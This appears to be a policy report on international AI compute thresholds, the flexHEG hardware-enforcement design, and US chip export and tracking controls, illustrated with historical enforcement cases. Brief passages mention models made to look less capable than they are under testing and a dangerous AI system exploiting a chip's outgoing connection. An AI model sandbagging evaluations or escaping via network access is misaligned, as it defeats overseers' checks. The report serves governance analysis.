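The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin restricting training at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, at or below those in national law. The proposals also differ on who could change the threshold later.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the threshold at 10²¹ and have all member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. A yearly review may be too slow. Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months.

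Scher and colleagues' draft agreement puts the United States and China in charge. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. The model from the start of this report, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would be at 36 times the first limit. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the drafters would rather stop training too early than too late.

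An Executive Council governs the treaty by consensus, with the two countries as its first members. The council appoints the Director-General of a technical body and can recall that person. If waiting would endanger security, the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries can join the treaty without getting a vote on the council. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is realistic because no agreement would work without these two powers, and flexible because fewer parties have to agree to a change.

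Suppose researchers find a method that cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third. The Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³. A month later one of the two governments refuses to approve the change, and the threshold returns to 10²⁴, although a model trained with that much compute is now as capable as one that used to need 3 × 10²⁴. The draft tries to avoid such disputes by also restricting research into better training methods, which is far more intrusive than limiting compute.

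David Dalrymple, who with Nora Ammann proposed the tamper-proof processor discussed in the previous section, has suggested giving experts more power. His plan has two thresholds. Above the lower one, inspectors with no conflict of interest would watch the training and could pause it. Above the upper one, training would be illegal by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that AI abilities would not jump when a pause ended. A neutral international board of experts could vote to lower them, through a fast but formal procedure, when a discovery made training more efficient. A run above the upper threshold would be allowed only if a supermajority of the board found its safety case convincing and the representatives of all the states agreed.

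This is close to the arrangement in which representatives set a limit on risk and experts translate it into compute. States would express how much risk they accept through the schedule, and the board would correct for technical progress. The FRONTIER Act would do the reverse, letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. The board would still make some value judgements. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient covers a wide range, and the board would have to decide how cautious to be within it. The states would also have to agree on who counts as neutral. A government that insists on a veto, as Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to do, might not join a treaty that let outside experts tighten the limits.

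### Lower limits are harder to check

A strict threshold protects people only if somebody can find the chips that could be used to exceed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping violations in facilities that inspectors already monitor, bringing newly made chips into such facilities, and finding existing hidden chips. As thresholds fall, the third job fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the other two to remain feasible, because inspectors can monitor each known chip and only a few factories can make new ones.

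Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites and located the facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A data centre a tenth of the size would take a month, and satellites might miss it.

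Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But inspectors would then have to look for very small clusters, so a treaty with a low threshold depends more on whistleblowers, sales records and spies than one with a high threshold does. Technology built into chips can help with those that governments know about.

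### A processor, an enclosure and a signed ruleset

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew out of an idea of Dalrymple's. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe it in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. It adds two pieces of hardware to an AI chip, and a set of rules that people can change:

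- The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can see the data and instructions that pass in and out, check them against rules, and block work that breaks a rule.
- The secure enclosure surrounds both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If it detects interference, it erases the secret keys inside. It can also disable the AI chip permanently.
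- The ruleset is the list of machine-readable rules that the guarantee processor applies.

Cryptographic signatures determine who controls the ruleset. Each party whose approval is required keeps a secret key, and the guarantee processor holds a matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but can't produce one. A new ruleset takes effect only if it carries the required signatures. The hardware would be the same whether the approver was the chip's owner, a single government or a group of states.

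Suppose the ruleset limits a training run to 10²⁶ operations, and a developer spreads a run over 20,000 chips. The guarantee processors exchange unforgeable counts, add them up, and stop the run at the limit. Chips that counted only their own work could not do this. The processors can also confirm to a foreign inspector that the run stayed below 10²⁶ without revealing the exact count or anything else about the model. Petrie and colleagues see this as the main attraction for rival states, which want proof of each other's restraint without having to reveal their own technology.

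### Whom the design protects

In a talk in February 2025, Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, listed five requirements that hardware should meet before anyone calls it a flexHEG.

| Requirement | Whom it protects |
|---|---|
| The hardware never helps anyone read or alter the owner's data, whatever updates it later receives | The owner, against governments and the chipmaker |
| All core functions work without any outgoing connection | The owner, against secret surveillance; the public, against a dangerous AI system that might use such a connection |
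| The governing authority can block computations even if the owner resists with a foreign government's help | The public, and states that keep to the rules |
| The hardware blocks computations only under policies that the authority has disclosed | The owner, against a hidden off-switch |
| A cryptographic procedure can change the policies, change who approves them, and rule out some future policies for good | States that join later, and people who fear what later rule-setters might do |

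Three of the five protect the owner. This matters for adoption as well as fairness, because a company or state would be foolish to fill its data centres with chips that a rival could use to read its data. The disclosure requirement has an exception for confidential material in safety tests.

Dalrymple wants approvers to be able to change a policy about every ten minutes so they can respond to an emergency. Hardware can receive updates that quickly, but several governments would rarely agree on one in ten minutes. States that wanted to act that fast would have to give somebody emergency powers in advance, with a time limit like the one Scher and colleagues set for their Director-General.

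### Proving compliance or enforcing it

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two kinds of agreement that states could build on such chips.

In a verification agreement, the chips produce proof that their owner has followed certain norms, but they don't stop the owner from breaking them. A state that breaks the norms, or stops supplying proof, can expect the others to retaliate, most likely by dropping their own restraint. Because the owner always knows what the chips are proving and can refuse to prove it, the agreement gives governments little new power over anyone. But it can collapse suddenly, since every party still has unrestricted chips and can immediately use them for forbidden work.

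In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work. A government that wanted to leave the agreement couldn't rewrite the ruleset alone. It would have to make new chips without guarantee processors, and no country now has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so the other states would have time to react. Smaller or less advanced states would also get a lasting say in how people use AI if they held one of the keys.

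A ruleset that no state can leave quickly is dangerous if it fails on one side only. If a flaw in the chips freed one state from the rules, its rivals would still be bound, and the freed state could refuse to sign any change that released them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make some major states reject such an agreement. A binding agreement also requires more of the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the enclosure only has to show that somebody has tampered with it if it is used for verification, but must also disable the chip if it is used to enforce a promise about the future.

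States could combine the two. The ruleset might ban a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright and require developers of other powerful models to share test results that the chips have certified.

Governments could also ask for chips that run only with a current operating licence, which would let them act against individual users. If a shipment of chips disappeared, a government could refuse to renew their licences. It could also shut down a newspaper's or an opponent's AI systems in the same way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that users would lose access only if all of those states refused.

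### How approvers would change the rules

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic procedure for a ruleset agreement:

1. Every approver must sign a new ruleset. The approvers would be a few major states or groups of states, and smaller countries could share a key as a bloc.
2. Each ruleset expires after a period written into it, such as three months. Owners must install a new one by then, or their chips lock.
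3. If the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Requiring unanimity prevents a group of states from writing rules against one of the others. Because the rules expire, owners have to install new ones, including stricter ones they dislike. Allowing extensions prevents a single government from shutting down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a state that had publicly agreed to stricter rules could keep some of its own chips on the old ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore ask for more signatures or make chips prove which ruleset they were running.

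They also discuss a baseline ruleset, which a chip would fall back on if its current rules expired. It might allow any computation on a small enough cluster and let approved models keep running. They compare it to a bill of rights, because no later ruleset could take these uses away. They expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

A ruleset could also restrict future rulesets. The simplest restriction is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would not have to worry about updates tightening the rules, but approvers could not respond to a new danger. A ratchet makes most sense if the first ruleset is very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and approvers then add exceptions for work that proves safe. Restrictions that states might value more are harder to write. For example, no programmer knows how to express "future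 rules must not disadvantage any particular state" as a condition that a chip can check.

### A dispute among three approvers

Suppose three states, A, B and C, are the approvers, and their chips enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations that expires on 31 March. In February, new tests suggest that models trained with only 3 × 10²⁵ operations can be dangerous. A wants to lower the limit to 10²⁵ and B to 3 × 10²⁵. C doubts the tests and wants to keep 10²⁶.

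A and B could probably agree on a new limit, but C won't sign it, so it won't take effect. Any two states can extend the old limit. If A and B do, it stays at 10²⁶ until the end of June, which is what C wanted, and C doesn't have to act to get it.

A and B could also both refuse to extend. C's signature alone isn't enough, so the chips would lock in all three countries on 1 April. This would hurt A and B too, but if C owns 70% of the chips, it has the most to lose and might accept a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ to avoid the shutdown. Or it might decide that A and B are bluffing. Aarne and Petrie worry that two of three approvers could use this power to extract concessions unrelated to safety, though they note that some people would welcome it as a way to force a reluctant state to accept a higher degree of safety.

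A baseline ruleset would strengthen A and B. If expired chips could still run finished models but couldn't do large training runs, hospitals and businesses would hardly notice the expiry. Two states that wanted stricter limits on training might even do better by letting the rules lapse than by extending them. C would foresee this when negotiating the treaty and might refuse the baseline.

According to Aarne and Petrie, a unanimous system tends to be as risk-tolerant as its most risk-tolerant approver. In the example, this is true of attempts to tighten the limit, leaving aside the threat of a shutdown. But if C asked to raise the limit to 10²⁷, A, the most cautious state, could block the change. Unanimity protects whatever rule is already in force, so the first ruleset matters a great deal. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ still favours C over time, because it permits increasingly capable models as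 training becomes more efficient, and A and B can't lower the limit without C's consent.

### Nine votes, seven to pass

States could vote instead. Suppose they share nine votes, and a new ruleset needs seven. A group that wants to block a proposal must leave its supporters with at most six votes, so it needs three. In general, if there are n votes and k are needed to pass a rule, blocking takes

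n − k + 1 = 9 − 7 + 1 = 3 votes.

Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed for a veto as n − k, which would be two here. That can't be right, because the other seven votes would be enough to pass the rule. A government that accepted two votes in negotiations, believing they gave it a veto, could be outvoted.

If the United States and China each had three votes and three other members had one each, either power could block any change alone, while the other three could block one only by voting together. If instead three large members had two votes each and three small members had one each, no member could block a change alone, but any two of the large members could do so together.

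Without vetoes, the rule no longer depends on the most risk-tolerant member. A stricter limit passes with seven of the nine votes, so the other states can overrule up to two votes that will accept almost any risk. But they can also use their majority to harm a member with two votes, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only that member uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. A state might still prefer voting if it couldn't tell whether it would later be outvoted or be threatened by another state's recklessness.

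### Would states keep their word?

Critics say that any agreement would collapse because each side could gain by breaking it first. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival blocs. The value of the agreement to each bloc is 1. If a bloc breaks it, both race, and the winner gets a prize worth W. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability p and hurts both. The bloc that breaks the agreement first wins with probability q if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it is therefore worth

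W × (1 − p) × q,

and both blocs keep to the agreement if this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie's main example takes W = 1.5 and p = 10%. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.35 × q, which is less than 1 as long as q is below 74%. So a bloc would need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating paid, and the authors think fast detection would keep the odds well below that. Other values give different answers:

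| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Breaking the agreement pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 30% | 29% |

In an even race q is 50%, so a bloc that valued victory five times as much as the agreement (W = 5) would break it without any head start, even with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to W. They consider 1.5 reasonable, but say that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a W between 2 and 10.

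Their paper also contains a mistake that makes agreements look safer when W is high. It says that cooperation is stable whatever the value of q if p is greater than 1/W. Even a certain winner, with q = 1, would gain W × (1 − p), and this is below 1 only if

p > 1 − 1/W.

The two formulas agree when W is 2. When W is 5, the required chance of catastrophe is 20% under the paper's formula and 80% under the correct one. In the main example, where W is 1.5, the paper's figure is 67% and the correct one is 33%, so the mistake makes agreements look less safe than they are in that case.

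Much depends on treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose a race to other people than see AI destroy both sides, as Aarne and Petrie admit. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the other numbers stayed the same, breaking the agreement would be worth

0.9 × (1.5q + 0.5 × (1 − q)) = 0.9 × (q + 0.5),

and it would pay once q passed 61%.

The model also assumes that the two blocs are equally strong and value everything alike, that the smallest violation ends the agreement, and that leaders act on the true chance of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raise it to 10% because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous. But leaders would act on their own beliefs, and they might not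 share the researchers' worries.

A bloc that is already ahead may never join the agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning and the other values match the main example, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. For it to join, the weaker bloc would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08, or the leader would have to believe catastrophe is more likely. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth only 0.96.

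Aarne and Petrie use the model to argue that verification agreements are probably more stable than rulesets. If one bloc breaks a verification agreement, the other can respond at once, so q stays near 50%. A bloc that escaped a ruleset might get a long lead, because its rival would still be bound by the rules. This argument is reasonable for successful escapes, but the model doesn't include the chance that an escape fails, and the purpose of a ruleset is to make escape difficult.

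### What the signatures can and can't do

FlexHEG would largely achieve the separation of authority argued for in the previous section. A chipmaker without an approver's key can't change the compute limit, even if it would gain a lot by doing so. Dalrymple has proposed both a way to set thresholds and a tool to enforce them, but he would have no vote under either proposal.

Other countries still have to trust that the chipmaker built what it promised. Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole design, have experts from rival states question each choice in it, and keep inspectors in the factories. Rival blocs could also each make a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would take some finished chips apart. If they examined one chip in a thousand at random, and a factory had altered 1,000 chips, the probability that at least one altered chip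 was in the sample would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The approvers could have enormous power over AI. Dalrymple mentioned in his talk that flexHEGs could support tradable permits for advanced AI agents, with perhaps 50,000 for the whole world. Whoever chose that number would decide how much work AI could do and, through the price of a permit, who could afford it. Aarne and Petrie want to confine agreements to real threats to international security, keep enforcement hardware out of phones and personal computers, and write protections into national law. These promises would depend on governments keeping them. The protections built into the hardware, such as a baseline ruleset and limits on future rules, would be harder to undo, but Aarne and Petrie also find them the most difficult parts to build.

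Governments, rather than parliaments, would presumably hold the keys. If rulesets expired every three months, officials might sign four a year, with little time for public debate. A legislature could keep control of the central judgement, how much risk to accept, by passing a law that sets limits and requires a new vote before anyone signs a ruleset outside them. This would not protect people in countries without a key, and people in countries that shared a key would have only a partial say.

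FlexHEGs, like simpler chips that only count operations, often can't tell whether a computation is harmful, because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, misuse usually depends on what somebody does with the result. Tests run on the chip would help, but Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to make them reliable when a developer wants a model to look less capable than it is. States would still need police, inspectors and courts to deal with most of their concerns about AI.

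States would have to agree on how powerful a chip must be to need a guarantee processor. This threshold would be outside the system of signatures, which could not stop a country with its own factories from making unrestricted chips above it. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate the threshold continually, as they would any other treaty term.

### What exists in late 2026

FlexHEG still had several unsolved technical problems when its developers published the design in April 2025. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Building the hardware into new AI chips could not have met the 2027 target. They estimated that changing the leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all.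 If chipmakers began in December 2026, the transition would end between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, and changing their software or firmware faster still, but both would probably be less secure.

Some of the components already exist. Nvidia's chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in hardware and allows some checks on what the chip is running. In April 2025 it did not yet cover jobs that used several chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors a chip from outside by measuring its power use.

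People who design treaties do not yet rely on chips alone. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that techniques for checking chips remotely were at an early stage, and their draft gives inspectors continuous physical access at first. The system Koopmanschap and Barten described in July 2026 also starts with inspectors in the data centres, supported by cameras, power measurements and on-chip checks. If doubt remained about what a facility was doing after all of these, its operator would have to cut the power.

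## Cases in which the rule and the tool had different makers

No group of states has yet enforced an AI rule with signed rulesets, so evidence about separating rule-setters from tool builders has to come from other systems. The V-chip in American televisions, the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban, and Chicago's red-light cameras all have long records. American controls on AI chips are newer, and Congress was still changing them in December 2026.

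These cases can show how separation works and how it fails, but they aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. A fair count would also need cases in which one body wrote the rule and built the tool.

### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new American televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to include a device, later known as the V-chip, that let viewers block programmes by rating. Congress left the ratings to the television industry, since government ratings would have invited a challenge under the First Amendment. The industry had a year to produce ratings that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found acceptable. If it failed, the FCC would recommend its own system.

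The industry produced one, and the FCC approved it in 1998. The FCC also set technical rules for manufacturers, who had to put the V-chip in all new sets of that size by January 2000. It works like this:

1. A network or producer rates an episode. TV-14, for example, means that it may be unsuitable for children under 14, and an added V means that it is violent.
2. The station sends the rating along with the programme.
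3. The television compares the rating with a limit that a parent has set.
4. If the rating is over the limit, the screen goes blank until somebody enters a code.

The manufacturers had no say in what a child could watch. The ratings were the weak point, because the networks rated their own programmes and a stricter rating could put off advertisers. In 1998 a study for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, found that about four in five programmes containing violence had no V label. Some were probably too mild to need one. But if a network left the label off a violent episode, the chip would let it through while working as its makers intended. AI developers who test their own models are in a similar position to the networks, since a threshold can be no more reliable than the measurement compared with it.

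Viewers could complain to a monitoring board, but the industry ran it. In 2019 the FCC's staff told Congress that the board was not accessible or transparent enough.

Parents had authority over the limit but seldom used it. In a 2001 Kaiser survey, 40% of parents had a television with a V-chip, but more than half of them didn't know they had one. Only 17% of the parents with a V-chip used it, or about 7% of all parents. Leaving the decision to parents, who had the best claim to make it, had little effect because most of them never made it.

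Early V-chips also recognised only the television and film industries' ratings. A church or a parents' group could publish stricter ratings, but a television couldn't read them. PICS, the labelling system for web pages, accepted anyone's labels. The FCC later required digital televisions to be able to respond to changes in the rating system, so that viewers wouldn't need new sets to use a new system.

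### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, or airborne radioactive particles and gases. Host countries generally run the stations and send the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

The scientists who designed the network advised the treaty's negotiators but had no vote on whether to ban nuclear tests. Governments set up a Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva in 1976, and over the next two decades it worked out how to exchange seismic data and ran three large international trials. Negotiators therefore had a good idea of what a network could detect before they agreed on a ban.

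The data centre's programs combine signals from several stations to estimate where and when an event happened, and analysts then correct the results. The centre also screens out events that look natural. An event many kilometres underground is almost certainly an earthquake, and earthquakes usually produce stronger surface waves than explosions of similar size. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to states, so the centre doesn't declare that any of the remaining events was a nuclear test.

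A state that suspects a test can ask for an inspection on the ground. At least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council must vote for it, so by the formula in the previous section it takes

51 − 30 + 1 = 22

members to block one, by voting against or abstaining. No single state has a veto.

This division appeals to rival governments because they can accept data from Vienna without giving an international official the power to accuse them. They can also check the centre's conclusions, because every member state can have the raw data. The drawback is that ambiguous data may stay ambiguous. In May 2010 stations in Japan and South Korea picked up traces of radioactive material, and a Swedish physicist later argued that North Korea had carried out a small test. Seismologists studied the one suspicious tremor that others had found and concluded that it was probably an earthquake. Under the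 treaty, the data centre had no authority to settle the matter.

The most serious failure is that the treaty has not entered into force, which has nothing to do with the tool. It can't do so until 44 named states have ratified it, and after Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine were missing, including the United States and China. Until then there is no Executive Council and nobody can order an inspection. North Korea, which never signed, tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017, and the unfinished network detected all six. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, as it could have done without the treaty.

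Hosts can also switch off their stations. Several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data for days after an explosion at a missile test site in August 2019. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary.

Finally, the tool can't detect every violation of the rule. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about a kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT) anywhere in the world. It often detects much smaller ones, but could miss a test equal to a few kilograms of TNT. The treaty bans that test too, at least as the United States reads it. In 2019 American officials said Russia was probably carrying out such tests, Russia denied it, and the network could not show who was right. Small clusters of chips could escape detection in the same way under an AI treaty with a very low compute threshold.

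### Chicago's red-light cameras

In 2003, Chicago began using cameras to catch drivers who ran red lights. A private company, Redflex, installed and ran them. When a car entered an intersection after the light had turned red, the system took photographs and recorded how long the yellow light had lasted. Company staff checked the record before passing it on for review on the city's behalf. The car's owner got a $100 ticket and could contest it before a city hearing officer.

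Illinois law forbids paying a camera company for each ticket. This removes one incentive to catch as many drivers as possible, but a company could still earn more by running more cameras. Redflex, Chicago's camera company, bribed John Bills, the city official who oversaw the programme, to help it win and expand the contract. Chicago dropped Redflex after the *Chicago Tribune* exposed its dealings with Bills, and in 2016 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The city and Redflex formally had separate jobs, but bribery gave the tool's builder influence over how widely the city used it.

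Xerox took over the cameras in early 2014. Yellow lights in Chicago were supposed to last at least 3 seconds, and under Redflex the city had not accepted tickets when the recorded time was shorter. That October the city's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, reported that the transportation department had told Xerox to accept tickets with yellow times down to 2.9 seconds. He found about 77,000 of them, worth

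77,000 × $100 = $7.7 million.

The department said that small electrical variations could make a 3-second light register as slightly shorter. That is plausible, and a tenth of a second is only about 1.3 metres of driving at 30 miles an hour. But if the equipment is that imprecise, a recorded 2.95 seconds might mean that the driver had the full 3 seconds or that the light was too short. The new setting shifted the benefit of the doubt from the driver to the city, which collected the fines.

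The city ordered the change, so keeping Xerox out of rule-making would not have prevented it. The department changed what the rule meant in practice by altering a number in the tool, and the public learned of this only from the inspector general. The city then agreed to go back to 3 seconds.

Chicago handled a similar decision better in 2017. It had been ticketing drivers who entered a junction more than 0.1 seconds after the light turned red. Researchers at Northwestern University recommended a longer grace period, and the city announced one of 0.3 seconds. This time, drivers could read the reasons and object. A flexHEG's signatures would make it harder to change a setting quietly, if the setting was in the ruleset and somebody published it.

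### Where is the chip?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy chips in a third country and send them on. Cotton's *Chip Security Act*, a Senate bill from May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every advanced chip be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The department could also have kept a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it.

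One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most

200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km away.

Sanya, on China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A faster reply therefore proves that the chip isn't in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it.

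Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in June for the annual defence bill, is more flexible. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue a final rule, after consulting chip companies, security experts and academics. The department could accept timed messages, on-site inspections, or regular statements from a trusted American company that it still had all its chips. The amendment would not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware. It would also let the department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, with 30 days' notice to Congress.

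Congress would thus set the aim and let the department choose the means, which avoids writing a particular technology into law before anyone knows how well it works. But a timed message and a company's own statement are very different kinds of evidence. If the department accepted mostly statements, it would leave the companies to check themselves, much as the networks did with their ratings.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by a large majority in 2026, according to Mondaq, and the Senate put a version in its defence bill. Support grew after *The New York Times* reported in October that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues.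 China called the espionage claims unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the Act's sponsors won the approval of the last senator they needed to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks. The version they described would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

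### Who is using the chip?

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. A chip that correctly reports its location in Malaysia would not reveal the rental. The Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access in November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, so the public could comment only on a rule already in force.

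Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers access by companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, whoever will use them.

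The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of speed that also takes account of the number format. National Law Review (2026) converts this to 758 Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, that many chips perform

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

A Chinese developer that rented just under the limit would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's. The rule therefore strictly limits large training runs but allows smaller ones and the use of finished models.

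In an unusually frank announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, attributes the writing and direction of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

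Here the Bureau enforces a rule that other departments wrote, which causes problems. Data centres that already supply "significant" computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days to get a licence, but WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "significant". The Bureau must now decide what the other departments meant by it.

The Bureau may also lack the authority to enforce the whole rule. It previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, which Congress had not done. Now it argues that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, because an older rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. A company that relied on the earlier advice has reason to object, and courts no longer have to defer to the Bureau's reading under *Chevron*.

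No device checks compliance with the rule. Chip sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. Sellers are therefore responsible for much of the checking, although they may lose a sale by checking thoroughly.

### Nvidia as builder, seller and lobbyist

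Nvidia makes AI chips, sells them under export controls and tries to influence those controls. It also makes Fleet Intelligence, a program that reports where chips are and whether they are working properly. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use the program. Nvidia said the program covered more than 100,000 chips, which is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips from all makers that Epoch AI counted.

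The program runs on the customer's servers and sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers can use the results to show American auditors where their chips are. Nvidia could therefore see early signs that one of its own customers is diverting chips. It would be safer if the Commerce Department received the same data directly, or if somebody else checked a sample of the reports against the actual chips.

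Nvidia and others in the industry have raised three main objections to compulsory tracking.

#### It may not work

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act and a physicist by training, replied in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account, which MIT Technology Review first published. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Seventeen days later, the company required some customers to use its own tracking program.

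Neither fact fully answers the objection. Customers who run Fleet Intelligence want to cooperate, but a smuggler can leave it off. Officials could treat any chip that isn't reporting as suspicious, but if 1% of 100,000 legally held chips were offline on a given day, they would have 1,000 false alarms to sort through. Foster's account shows that Nvidia thought it could meet the bill's requirements, but not that the result would catch most smugglers.

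#### It could make chips less secure

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against kill switches and back doors in chips because hackers could find and use them too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to location checks. Since manufacturers also sell the same chips in the United States, an attacker who broke the mechanism might learn where the American government keeps its chips, or disable them.

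Supporters of the Act can point to the June amendment, which doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, allows checks that need no new software, and would not apply to chips inside the United States. Reber's objection is therefore weak against that version but stronger against what might follow. The amendment allows the department to require better mechanisms later, and Foster plans a bill under which an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. The Center is right that such a device would be a valuable target.

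#### It would cost sales

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia warned in July of "a material impact on our business" from a bill on remote access. Honest customers may also wait longer. A sales executive at an American computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of checks. He still supported extra safeguards and would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get chips.

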